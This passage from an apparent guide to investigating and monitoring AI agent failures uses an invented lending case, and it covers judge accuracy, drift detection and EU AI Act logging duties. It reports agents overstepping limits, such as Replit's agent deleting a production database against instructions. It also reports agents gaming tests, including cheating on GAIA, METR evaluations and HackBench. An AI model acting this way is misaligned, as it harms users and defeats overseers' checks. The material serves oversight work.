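Better records help most. In the earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, full traces raised step accuracy from about 17% to 30%. Letting the tool rerun the system to test possible causes raised it to 33%. All these results assume that the tool has the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was about 28% with reruns and 26% without them.

Explicit checks also help. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the tool definitions, any written policy and the run so far, then writes rules that each step should satisfy. It tests the steps against these rules and gives a model the violations, with evidence, to help it identify the origin. For the lender, a natural rule would be that the reference sent to `get_credit_report` must match the one returned by `get_application`, a rule that step 2 of A-1042 breaks.

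The current AgentRx benchmark has 170 failed runs, up from 115 in an earlier version. On 39 failed customer-service runs for an online shop, the benchmark's closest task to lending, the checks raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. On failures from a system that diagnoses cloud outages, the checks raised it from 80.2% to 82.5%, but half of those runs had three steps or fewer.

True violations can also lead to the wrong step. In one run, an agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and based its plan on it. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

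A few tools also test their diagnoses. DoVer, built by Ma and colleagues, splits a failed run into separate attempts and has a model suggest a faulty step in each. It then edits the plan or instruction at that step and reruns the system from there. This turned 18 to 28% of failed attempts at general assistant tasks into successes, and confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of the diagnoses.

A successful repair is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems, because Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could fix the same failed run. Adding an instruction to double-check every reference might well prevent the error in A-1042, but it would work whether the wrong reference came from a note or from somewhere else.

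*AgenTracer* (2025) instead uses interventions to produce training data. It plants errors in successful runs and corrects steps in failed ones, which yields more than 2,000 runs where the origin of the failure is known. It then trains a small model on these runs. Jin and colleagues list its reported step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When as 37.3% and 20.7%, so ReCast has since scored higher.

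For a single complaint, the lender should have a person read the trace. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, which is not long to spend when somebody has wrongly lost a loan. Automated tools are more useful for sorting hundreds of failures or suggesting where the person should look first.

None of these tools would find the true origin of A-1042 from the failed run alone, because the agent wrote the note in a different run a week earlier. Jin and colleagues, for example, consider only the model's own actions within the failed run, so the best answer they could give would be the request for C-77.

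### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a business's live (production) database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes the incident in an entry dated July 19 in its public monitor of AI incidents.

Solozobov used the public record to reconstruct the incident as four events: the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, the command to delete the database, and the deletion. The order is known but the exact times are not, and the entry for reasoning is an empty placeholder. Solozobov then checked the record for the same seven kinds of evidence as in the vendors' trace formats:

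| Question | What the public record establishes |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It ran a command that deleted the production database |
| Who was operating it? | Established |
| What information did it have? | Partly established |
| What was the state afterwards? | Partly established |
| Which policy applied? | No evidence |
| What was it authorized to do? | No evidence |
| Why did it act? | Not open to inspection |

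The user had told the agent not to make such changes, but the command worked, so the agent's access to the database must have allowed deletion. The record doesn't show who granted that access or whether they meant to. If the agent had been permitted only to read the production database, it could have ignored the instruction without doing any damage.

The record is also consistent with several explanations for the agent's behaviour. The instruction may have dropped out of the model's input during a long session. The model may have received it and acted against it, or treated the production database as a test copy. Each would need a different fix. The full text of the model call just before the deletion would show whether the instruction was still there, and might show whether the model was treating the database as a test copy. If asked afterwards, the agent would only give another explanation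 to test.

Solozobov's reconstruction covers only what an outsider can learn from public reports, and Replit may well have had much better records.

### Claude Code's decline in 2026

Outsiders can learn much more when a company publishes its own investigation. For example, Anthropic's post-mortem on the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 traced users' complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

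The history of changes to the product was the decisive record. The trace of one bad session might show that the agent had reasoned very little or lost track of its earlier work. To find out why, an investigator would also need to know which version the session used and what had changed in it. Because three changes were affecting users at once, searching for one faulty step would have been the wrong approach. The post-mortem is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check it against the internal records.

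The lender can make the same comparison for A-1042 within minutes. If the document check on day 1 and the refusal on day 8 used the same versions of the model, harness and instructions, an update between them can't have caused the error. If the versions differ, the lender should run the test of the note on both sets before concluding that the note alone caused the error.

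## Monitoring performance over many runs

An investigation explains one bad decision, but the lender also needs to know how many bad decisions its agent makes and whether that number is rising. It can learn this only by measuring thousands of runs.

### What to measure

The last column of this table covers an invented day on which the agent handles 10,000 applications and people review 300 of its decisions.

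| Measure | Formula | Invented day |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Runs that end in a saved decision / all runs | 9,800 / 10,000 = 98% |
| Task success | Correct decisions / decisions that somebody has checked | 282 / 300 = 94% |
| Tool error rate | Failed tool calls / all tool calls | 200 / 40,000 = 0.5% |
| Steps per completed task | All model and tool calls / completed tasks | 90,000 / 9,800 = 9.2 |
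| Cost per completed task | Cost of all runs, including failed ones / completed tasks | $490 / 9,800 = 5 cents |
| Latency | Time from request to final output | Median 14 seconds, slowest 5% above 31 seconds |
| Human override rate | Decisions that reviewers change / decisions they review | 12 / 300 = 4% |
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts at one task that succeed | 0.78, from 100 test applications with five runs each |

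The cost measure includes failed runs because an agent that gave up on difficult applications would otherwise look cheap.

The override rate is the hardest to interpret because a low rate can mean either that the agent is doing well or that reviewers approve its decisions without reading them. On this day, a second, more careful check found 18 wrong decisions among the 300, but the reviewers had changed only 12 of them. The lender could test whether reviewers are reading the decisions by adding a few known errors to their queue.

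Most of these measures describe technical success, meaning that the software worked, so run A-1042 would look fine on them. It would lower the task success rate only if somebody checked the run.

### Reliability and average accuracy

Suppose two agents each get 90% of applications right. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of them, say those from self-employed people. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any application. If both handle every application five times, A gets 90% of them right all five times, but B does so for only 59% (0.9⁵). A's outcome consistency is 1 and B's is 0.64. The lender can work around A's failures by sending self-employed applicants to a person, but can't tell in advance which applications B will get wrong.

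Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all:

| Part | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
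| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of runs without a violation, severity of the violations |

Calibration means that an agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that it reports higher confidence on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The overall score averages the first three parts but leaves out safety, because an average would hide the great harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

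Researchers tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, with its randomness setting at zero where possible. They also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of the data and made 20% of tool calls fail.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress have brought only small improvements in reliability.

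This comparison probably makes progress look slower than it was. Most models already scored close to 1 for coping with tool faults, so the average had little room to rise. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, and the least accurate agent scored 0.80 on this measure, higher than ten of the other 14.

The individual measures are more informative. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. A lender that sent only the agent's least confident decisions to a reviewer might do little better than choosing decisions at random. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy to between 76% and 96% of its normal level. On the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

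The newest of these models came out in May 2026, so current ones may do better. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark and relied on a model to judge safety.

An agent can also score high on consistency while making bad decisions. In the invented replays of A-1042, outcome consistency was 0.64 when the agent had the wrong credit report and nearly always refused the loan, but only 0.49 when it had the right one.

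### Finding out which decisions were correct

Calculating task success requires labels, which are judgments of whether each decision was correct. The lender can get these labels from later events, from people or from another model.

Later events are convincing evidence of whether a decision was right, but they can take a long time to occur and don't cover every case. A borrower may take a year to default, and a refused applicant never has a loan to repay. The lender can therefore use repayment data to find bad approvals, but not wrongful refusals like the one in A-1042. Recent months also look better than they should, because fewer of their loans have had time to default. To compare January's loans with June's fairly, the lender should count defaults in each group the same number of months after approval.

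Some errors need no waiting, because ordinary code can catch a mismatched customer reference at once.

For everything else, people can review a random sample. In the invented sample of 300, 6% of decisions were wrong, so the true rate is roughly 3 to 9%. At five minutes per review, checking the sample takes 25 hours. Reviewers should also look at suspicious runs, but the lender must leave these extra reviews out of the estimate because they would make the error rate look too high.

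Human reviewers can disagree about whether an agent completed its task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had graduate students judge this from 931 recordings of agents operating phones. Any two students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the students resolved their disagreements by discussion.

### How accurate model judges are

A model judge reads a trace and labels it. Wang and colleagues tried six judging methods with five models on the same phone recordings. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, so the best judges agreed with the final labels about as often as two students agreed with each other. Showing the judge a sample of screenshots worked as well as more elaborate methods. The choice of model changed a given method's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

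Explicit criteria seem to help. In *iPrefBench* (2026), another test with phone agents, a judge checked each run against a list of specific requirements and agreed with a person on 95.7% of them.

A single accuracy figure can hide different kinds of error. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 expert-labelled runs by web agents. When the language-model judges called a run successful, they were right 77 to 89% of the time, but they recognized only 35 to 65% of the successful runs. They were good at noticing agents stuck in loops (F1 scores of 84 to 90%) but bad at noticing unintended side effects (27 to 34%), which would worry a lender more.

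*BabelJudge* (2026) lists "argument blindness" among the known weaknesses of judges. A judge with this weakness fails to notice that an agent passed the wrong value to a tool, as the agent did in A-1042.

What the judge reads matters a great deal. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where a script handled refunds perfectly, then planted one fault in each of 300 runs and left another 100 clean. One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply. Another used the same small open-weight model but read the whole trace, with instructions to check each step.

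| Runs flagged | Judge reading the reply | Judge checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| All faulty runs | 61% | 86% |
| Faulty runs that still had the right outcome | 45% | 77% |
| Clean runs | 33% | 0% |

Even the 61% overstates the judge's performance. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so the judge reading the reply couldn't have detected them. It still flagged 34 to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault type, but it flagged the clean versions just as often. A lender testing a judge should therefore run it on matching pairs of faulty and clean runs, and subtract the rate at which it flags clean runs from the rate at which it flags faulty ones.

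Checking each step also missed most cases of one fault, which added an invented promise to the reply in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording all eight times and the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking a majority vote of three judgments tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the judge tended to make the same mistake each time.

The ranking was less clear when a model, rather than the script, ran the support desk. Simple rules found 13 failures in 60 runs. In a later rerun of both judges, the judge checking each step caught six of these failures, and the judge reading the reply caught 11. But the judge reading the reply also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the rules, while the judge checking each step flagged four. Mohammadi used small, old models throughout, so a lender could expect better results from a current one, but the lender should still test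 any judge this way before trusting it.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 10% of the lender's decisions as wrong. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the judge misses some errors and raises some false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct decisions that it leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from an equation for the share of decisions that a judge will flag:

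observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula dates from 1978 and estimates how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the lender's true error rate is

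(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7%

In 10,000 decisions, this means about 667 errors. The judge flags 533 of them and 467 of the 9,333 correct decisions, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

The estimate depends on how accurately the lender has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which it has to do on decisions that people have labelled. If it measured specificity on 200 correct decisions, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98, and the corrected error rate would then range from 2.8% to 10.3%. Labelling more correct decisions would narrow this range far more than running the judge on more applications.

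The less accurate the judge is, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these errors grow in proportion to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For Mohammadi's judge of replies, the denominator is only 0.28, so any error would more than triple.

Measuring a judge's accuracy on one model's work and applying the result to another's is also risky. Suppose the lender switches its agent to a new model whose writing style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. If the true error rate stays at 6.7%, the old correction gives 9.2%, and the lender might cancel a harmless update. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one judge was much better at marking one model's answers than another's, and using the same correction for both gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

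Fiedler got steadier results from PPI++. This method starts with the error rate that people found in a random sample of current runs, then adjusts it for the difference between the judge's flag rates on all runs and on that sample. For example, if people found 6% of the sample wrong, and the judge flagged 9% of the sample but 10% of all runs, the estimate might rise to about 6.5%. The lender needs a new labelled sample for each model, but it should collect one after a change of model anyway.

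### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in an agent's performance over time. A new model, an edited prompt or a tool that returns data in a different format can cause it, and so can a change in the applicants. The lender should mark each version change on its charts.

To tell whether a change in results comes from the agent or the applicants, the operator can keep a fixed set of test applications and rerun them after every update. For a planned change, the operator can send a random half of new applications to each of the old and new versions over the same period. Rabanser and colleagues recommend such tests for reliability as well as accuracy, with alerts for statistically significant changes.

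Small changes need many runs. Suppose the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The usual approximation for the number of checked runs in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, counting changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is

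7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140 runs

in each period. The lender's agent completes that many in under three hours, but at five minutes each, people would need 95 hours to check them. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would do it much faster. It would need more runs, because its false alarms partly drown out the rise: its flag rate would go only from 6.5% to 8%. Detecting that takes about 4,700 runs per period, or half a day's traffic.

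The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty attempts at each of 57 test applications make 1,140 runs, but they provide much less information than single attempts at 1,140 different applications.

The judge can drift too. When Mohammadi updated the software that served the judge's model, without changing the model or the prompt, flags on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. A lender watching only the flag rate would have thought its agent had improved. The lender should rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled traces whenever it reruns the agent on its test applications.

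### Searching large collections of traces

All these measures count problems that somebody has already thought of. To find new problems, people have to read traces, but a random sample of 300 traces has only a 26% chance of including a problem that affects one run in 1,000.

Several tools now use a model to read every trace and answer a question about it, such as whether the agent ignored an instruction. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one such tool, Docent, helped its developers find benchmarks with unsolvable problems and models that ignored their instructions. It also describes a project in which a judge model read the code, outputs and data of five agents and flagged misuse of test data 23 times. Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute, lets researchers build a scanner for one kind of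 behaviour, such as refusals, and run it over many logs.

Other problems show up only when somebody compares traces. OpenAI gives the example of a specialist agent that misses the same signal run after run, where each miss might look like bad luck on its own.

A single trace can contain very little evidence of cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a collection of 169 runs in which research agents cheated. In 128 of these runs, the researchers had planted the cheating. The median run has over a million characters and 264 commands, and only one of those commands is a cheat.

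False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose 10 of the lender's 10,000 daily runs have a fault, and the lender searches for them with the same judge as before. The judge finds eight but also flags about 500 normal runs. A graded score makes this more manageable because people can start with the worst cases. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used one to look for cheating in 1,300 runs of long coding tasks. Its judge scored each run from 0 to 1, with about 0.3 for a first suspicious action and 0.85 or more for a finished product that deliberately bypassed the tests.

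Once a search reveals a new problem, the lender should try to write an exact rule that can find the other cases with few or no false alarms.

### Averages, alerts and gaming

An average can hide a group of customers for whom the agent often fails. Suppose 1% of applications contain a corrected customer reference, and a new memory system raises the error rate on these from 2% to 60%. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.58%. Detecting that overall rise would take about 10,400 checked runs per period, but 20 runs from the affected group would contain about 12 errors. The lender should track results separately for groups where it has reason to expect errors, such as applications with a corrected reference, joint applications and those where the agent used an old note.

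However, more charts mean more false alarms. If the lender tests 20 measures in each of 10 groups every day at the 5% level, it will get about 10 alerts a day even when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 nearly eliminates these, but detecting a rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 2,900 runs instead of 1,140. It is better to reserve alerts for a few measures that somebody would act on and review the rest once a week.

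Alerts about single runs are less reliable. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the flags from the judge that assesses replies would be correct. With so many false alerts, people will soon stop reading them.

The last danger is that the agent improves its score without getting better at the job. Princeton researchers found many cases in which an agent taking the GAIA test went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The answers were also in a folder the agent could open. The researchers have since closed both routes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating.

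A lender can cause a milder form of this by accident. If its engineers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until a judge of final messages raises fewer flags, the agent may write more convincing messages about equally bad decisions. The engineers should keep at least one measure that they don't use to adjust the instructions. A monthly review of randomly chosen decisions, by people who never see the judge's verdict, would be enough.

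## Which rules require records of an agent's actions

The law requires some of the records of its agent's actions that the lender would have good reason to keep anyway. Few laws mention agents, and most of the relevant ones apply because of what the agent is used for, such as deciding loans, or who uses it, such as a bank or a hospital.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules, so suppose the lender operates in the EU. The Act's logging duties for systems like the lender's agent start on December 2, 2027.

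### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because of its intended purpose, but not merely because it acts on its own. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes that count. One entry, which DLA Piper (2026) quotes, covers AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

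The lender's agent evaluates an individual's creditworthiness whenever it decides that person's application. This is true even if the agent combines the credit check with other functions, according to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. An agent that writes the lender's software or assesses only companies does not evaluate individuals' creditworthiness.

A credit check for a small personal loan may or may not be high-risk under the AI Act. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. On Skadden's reading, a credit check is high-risk if it determines access to an essential service, such as housing, a bank account or a mortgage, but not if it determines access to a premium credit card. The lender should still assume that its agent is high-risk for small loans, because the Act's recitals give access to financial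 resources as a reason for including credit checks.

Systems that only perform a narrow procedural task are also exempt. If the lender used a separate agent to check for missing documents, it might claim this exemption and log very little about that agent. That would be a mistake, because the error in A-1042 began in such a check. Cooley points out that an exempt provider must still register the system in an EU database.

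### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is short. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. Notes that an employee writes up afterwards would not be enough. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

| Purpose | Examples for the lender |
|---|---|
| Identifying situations where the system may present a risk, or where somebody has substantially modified it | A credit report that doesn't match the applicant, or a switch to a new model |
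| Helping the provider monitor the system after sale | Error rates, complaints and corrected decisions over many runs |
| Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation | Tool calls, failed runs and decisions that a reviewer changed |

A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.

Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't list any fields for a loan agent. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) confirms that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the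 Act as prescribing outcomes such as traceability, not architectures.

It's therefore unclear whether the lender must store prompts, notes from memory or tool arguments. The best argument that it must rests on the first of the three purposes, because a trace with only names and status codes can't help anybody identify the risk in A-1042. But the Act requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the lender could argue that a daily comparison with the credit bureau's records is enough.

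A compliant log also might not show which part of the agent failed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that the Act does not require anyone to account for each component's role in a single run. The most specific finding available under the Act is that a whole system failed to meet the requirements. A regulator could reach that finding on A-1042 without knowing whether the fault lay in the memory, the model or a tool.

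Some compliance guides cover more than the law requires. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for hiring systems. One item on it is whether the logs record each request to an outside AI component, the response and the component's version. A lender that rents a model from another company would be wise to record all three.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a company that tried to meet Article 12 with Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool. Developers could use it to inspect model calls and diagnose errors, and the project team judged that it served the first two purposes. But it identified users only by their organization, so it couldn't show which person had verified a result. The team counted this as a gap under Article 12, although the article requires the verifier's identity only for remote biometric identification. The lender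 has a better reason to record the reviewer's name, because it needs to show that somebody oversaw the agent.

### Whether the logs must be tamper-evident

Vendors often present tamper-evident logging as part of Article 12 compliance. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) advertises tamper-evident storage and a product that captures "the specific data Article 12 requires", including input classifications and human review events. Containment AI (2026) contrasts the "immutable" record its product makes with one that a company assembles later, and says the difference matters for Article 12.

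Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require logs to be immutable, signed or tamper-evident, and it lists specific data only for biometric systems. The developer of a log-signing tool admits this in Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, but argues that logs have no value as evidence if somebody could alter them undetected.

The lender's ordinary log is decent evidence of a request for C-77 if the credit bureau's log shows the same request. A regulator might still decide that editable logs don't make credit decisions traceable enough, so the lender should protect its logs. The recruitment checklist also suggests this with a question about detecting tampering. But the lender shouldn't pay extra for a product just because a vendor claims that Article 12 requires it.

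### What providers and deployers must do

The provider develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the lender buys a finished loan agent, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender builds the agent itself on a rented model, it is both provider and deployer.

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
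|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it logs automatically | Use it according to the instructions |
| Keeping logs | Keep the logs under its control | Keep the logs under its control |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitor the system in use and tell the provider about problems |
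| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the authorities | Tell the provider at once, then the authorities |
| Official requests | Give authorities access to the logs if they make a reasoned request | Cooperate with the authorities |

Both parties must usually keep logs for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them. C-71 should therefore have known that AI was involved before complaining.

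If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution keeps the logs with its other financial records and fulfils the deployer's duty to monitor the system by complying with those governance rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the institution's existing procedures may not cover things like an agent's memory, so it should check that they do.

The phrase "under its control" leaves a gap when a company rents the model. The vendor may hold records that the lender can't see, such as the full text of the model's reasoning. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The lender should use this agreement to ask for exact model versions and notice of changes. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life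 Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. *Agentic process evidence* stresses that this duty is separate from logging. For example, a lender could record every tool call and still have nobody who can stop a bad decision.

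The record-keeping and oversight duties overlap when somebody has to show that oversight was possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log may satisfy part of Article 12 but still fail as evidence of oversight under Article 14 if it lacks the information a person would have needed to reach the relevant judgment.

Suppose a loan officer had to approve every refusal, and the screen for A-1042 showed only "refuse: default within 12 months". The officer clicks "approve", and the log records a name, a time and an approval. But the officer had no way to discover that the report belonged to C-77. To show effective oversight, the lender would need to record what the officer saw and clicked, and the screen would need to show whose report it was.

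Good records alone don't fulfil the duty, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* also acknowledges. The officer also needs time to read the file and the authority to overrule the agent. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, though EU data protection law separately restricts decisions that software makes alone.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how its system performs, following a written plan. The lender's error rates, override rates and tests for drift would belong in that plan. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* similarly suggests using logs of the model's outputs to detect drift.

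The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. The rules for credit systems begin only three months later, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to change what its agent records. Monitoring data is also hard to create afterwards, because the lender can't calculate last year's override rate if nobody recorded the overrides.

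### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the latest dates:

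| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, this applies in financial services, and examples of such breaches include discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations.

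A-1042 is a borderline case for reporting. One mistaken refusal may not qualify, but the agent also obtained C-77's credit history without a good reason, which is arguably a privacy violation. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the same fault had affected hundreds of customers, so the forward search through the agent's records matters for deciding whether to report as well as for the repair.

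Suppose the lender is the provider and recognizes a serious incident on day 20, when C-71 complains. Its report is due no later than day 35. The lender can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it doesn't need to complete its replays before it first reports.

Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Deleting the note about C-77 on the first morning could break this rule. The lender should contact the authorities before it changes anything, even if it has already copied the evidence.

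A lender that bought its agent must tell the vendor immediately. If it can't reach the vendor, it must make the report itself. The Commission's draft guidance treats a vendor as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The lender should have its own copies of the logs, because it may have to write the report without the vendor's help.

Reports normally go to a national authority. If one company develops both the model and the system built on it, reports usually go to the Commission's AI Office instead, though many systems that financial institutions provide are an exception.

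Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms in the EU must send a first notice of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A failure that stopped all lending for a day might count as major, but A-1042 on its own almost certainly wouldn't.

### When the EU duties begin

High-risk systems were originally supposed to comply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the dates:

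| Type of system | Logging, oversight and related duties begin |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, including credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the change in the deadline to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Guides written before the change, including Containment AI's, still give the deadline as August 2, 2026.

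The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the duties on serious incidents and on monitoring after sale. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the Chapter IX duties probably have little practical effect on a loan agent until December 2027.

Older systems get a further exemption. If the lender puts its agent into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the agent's design changes significantly after that date. The exemption may not last long, because companies often change the models, instructions and tools in their agents. The amended text doesn't specify whether replacing the model is a significant change. To rely on the exemption, a lender will need a record of every version to show that the design hasn't changed significantly. Systems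 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 whether or not their design has changed.

### The logging standards

Two standards should eventually make Article 12 more concrete. One is ISO/IEC 24970, a forthcoming international standard. Its scope covers what a logging system should be able to do, requirements for the system, and an information model, which is a common structure for the entries. The standard is meant for use alongside risk management, so a company would first work out what could go wrong and then decide which events to log. The lender, for example, would log the customer reference at each step because of the risk of using the wrong person's credit report.

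The European draft, prEN 18229-1 ("AI Trustworthiness Framework, Part 1: Logging"), matters more for compliance, because a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The regulator then has to show why the system falls short. This presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

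Both standards were unfinished in June 2026. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the European draft was open for public comment until August 20, 2026. The committee can still change a draft after this stage, so a vendor can't yet truthfully claim that a product complies with the final European standard. The lender could read the drafts for ideas, but it should store its records in a form it can convert later.

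### What event logs leave out

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that even detailed event logs fall short when people and AI work together. Such logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come instead from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes a minimum schema with six kinds of record, which could apply to A-1042 like this:

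| Record | Meaning | Possible entry for A-1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | Authority passing between people and the system | The lender authorized the agent to decide small loans, and it never handed this case to a person |
| Declared and observed role | What the system was supposed to do and what it did | Declared: decide small loans. Observed: the same |
| Oversight checkpoints | Points at which a person could step in | None before the refusal |
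| Repair episodes | Attempts to correct a mistake or misunderstanding | The clerk corrected the application, but nobody corrected the agent's note |
| Grounding signals | Signs that people and the system had the same understanding | Nobody confirmed which customer the agent was assessing |
| Final decision ownership | The person or body responsible for the outcome | The lender, but no named employee |

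The fourth row is the most useful here. An ordinary trace of the refusal would not contain the clerk's correction, because the clerk made it in another system six days earlier. Linking the trace to the correction would show that the lender already had the right reference and failed to pass it on.

The paper's first illustration is a synthetic hiring workflow. The second is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a ticket to a family funeral and claim a reduced fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused the claim. The airline also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that suggestion and ordered the airline to pay.

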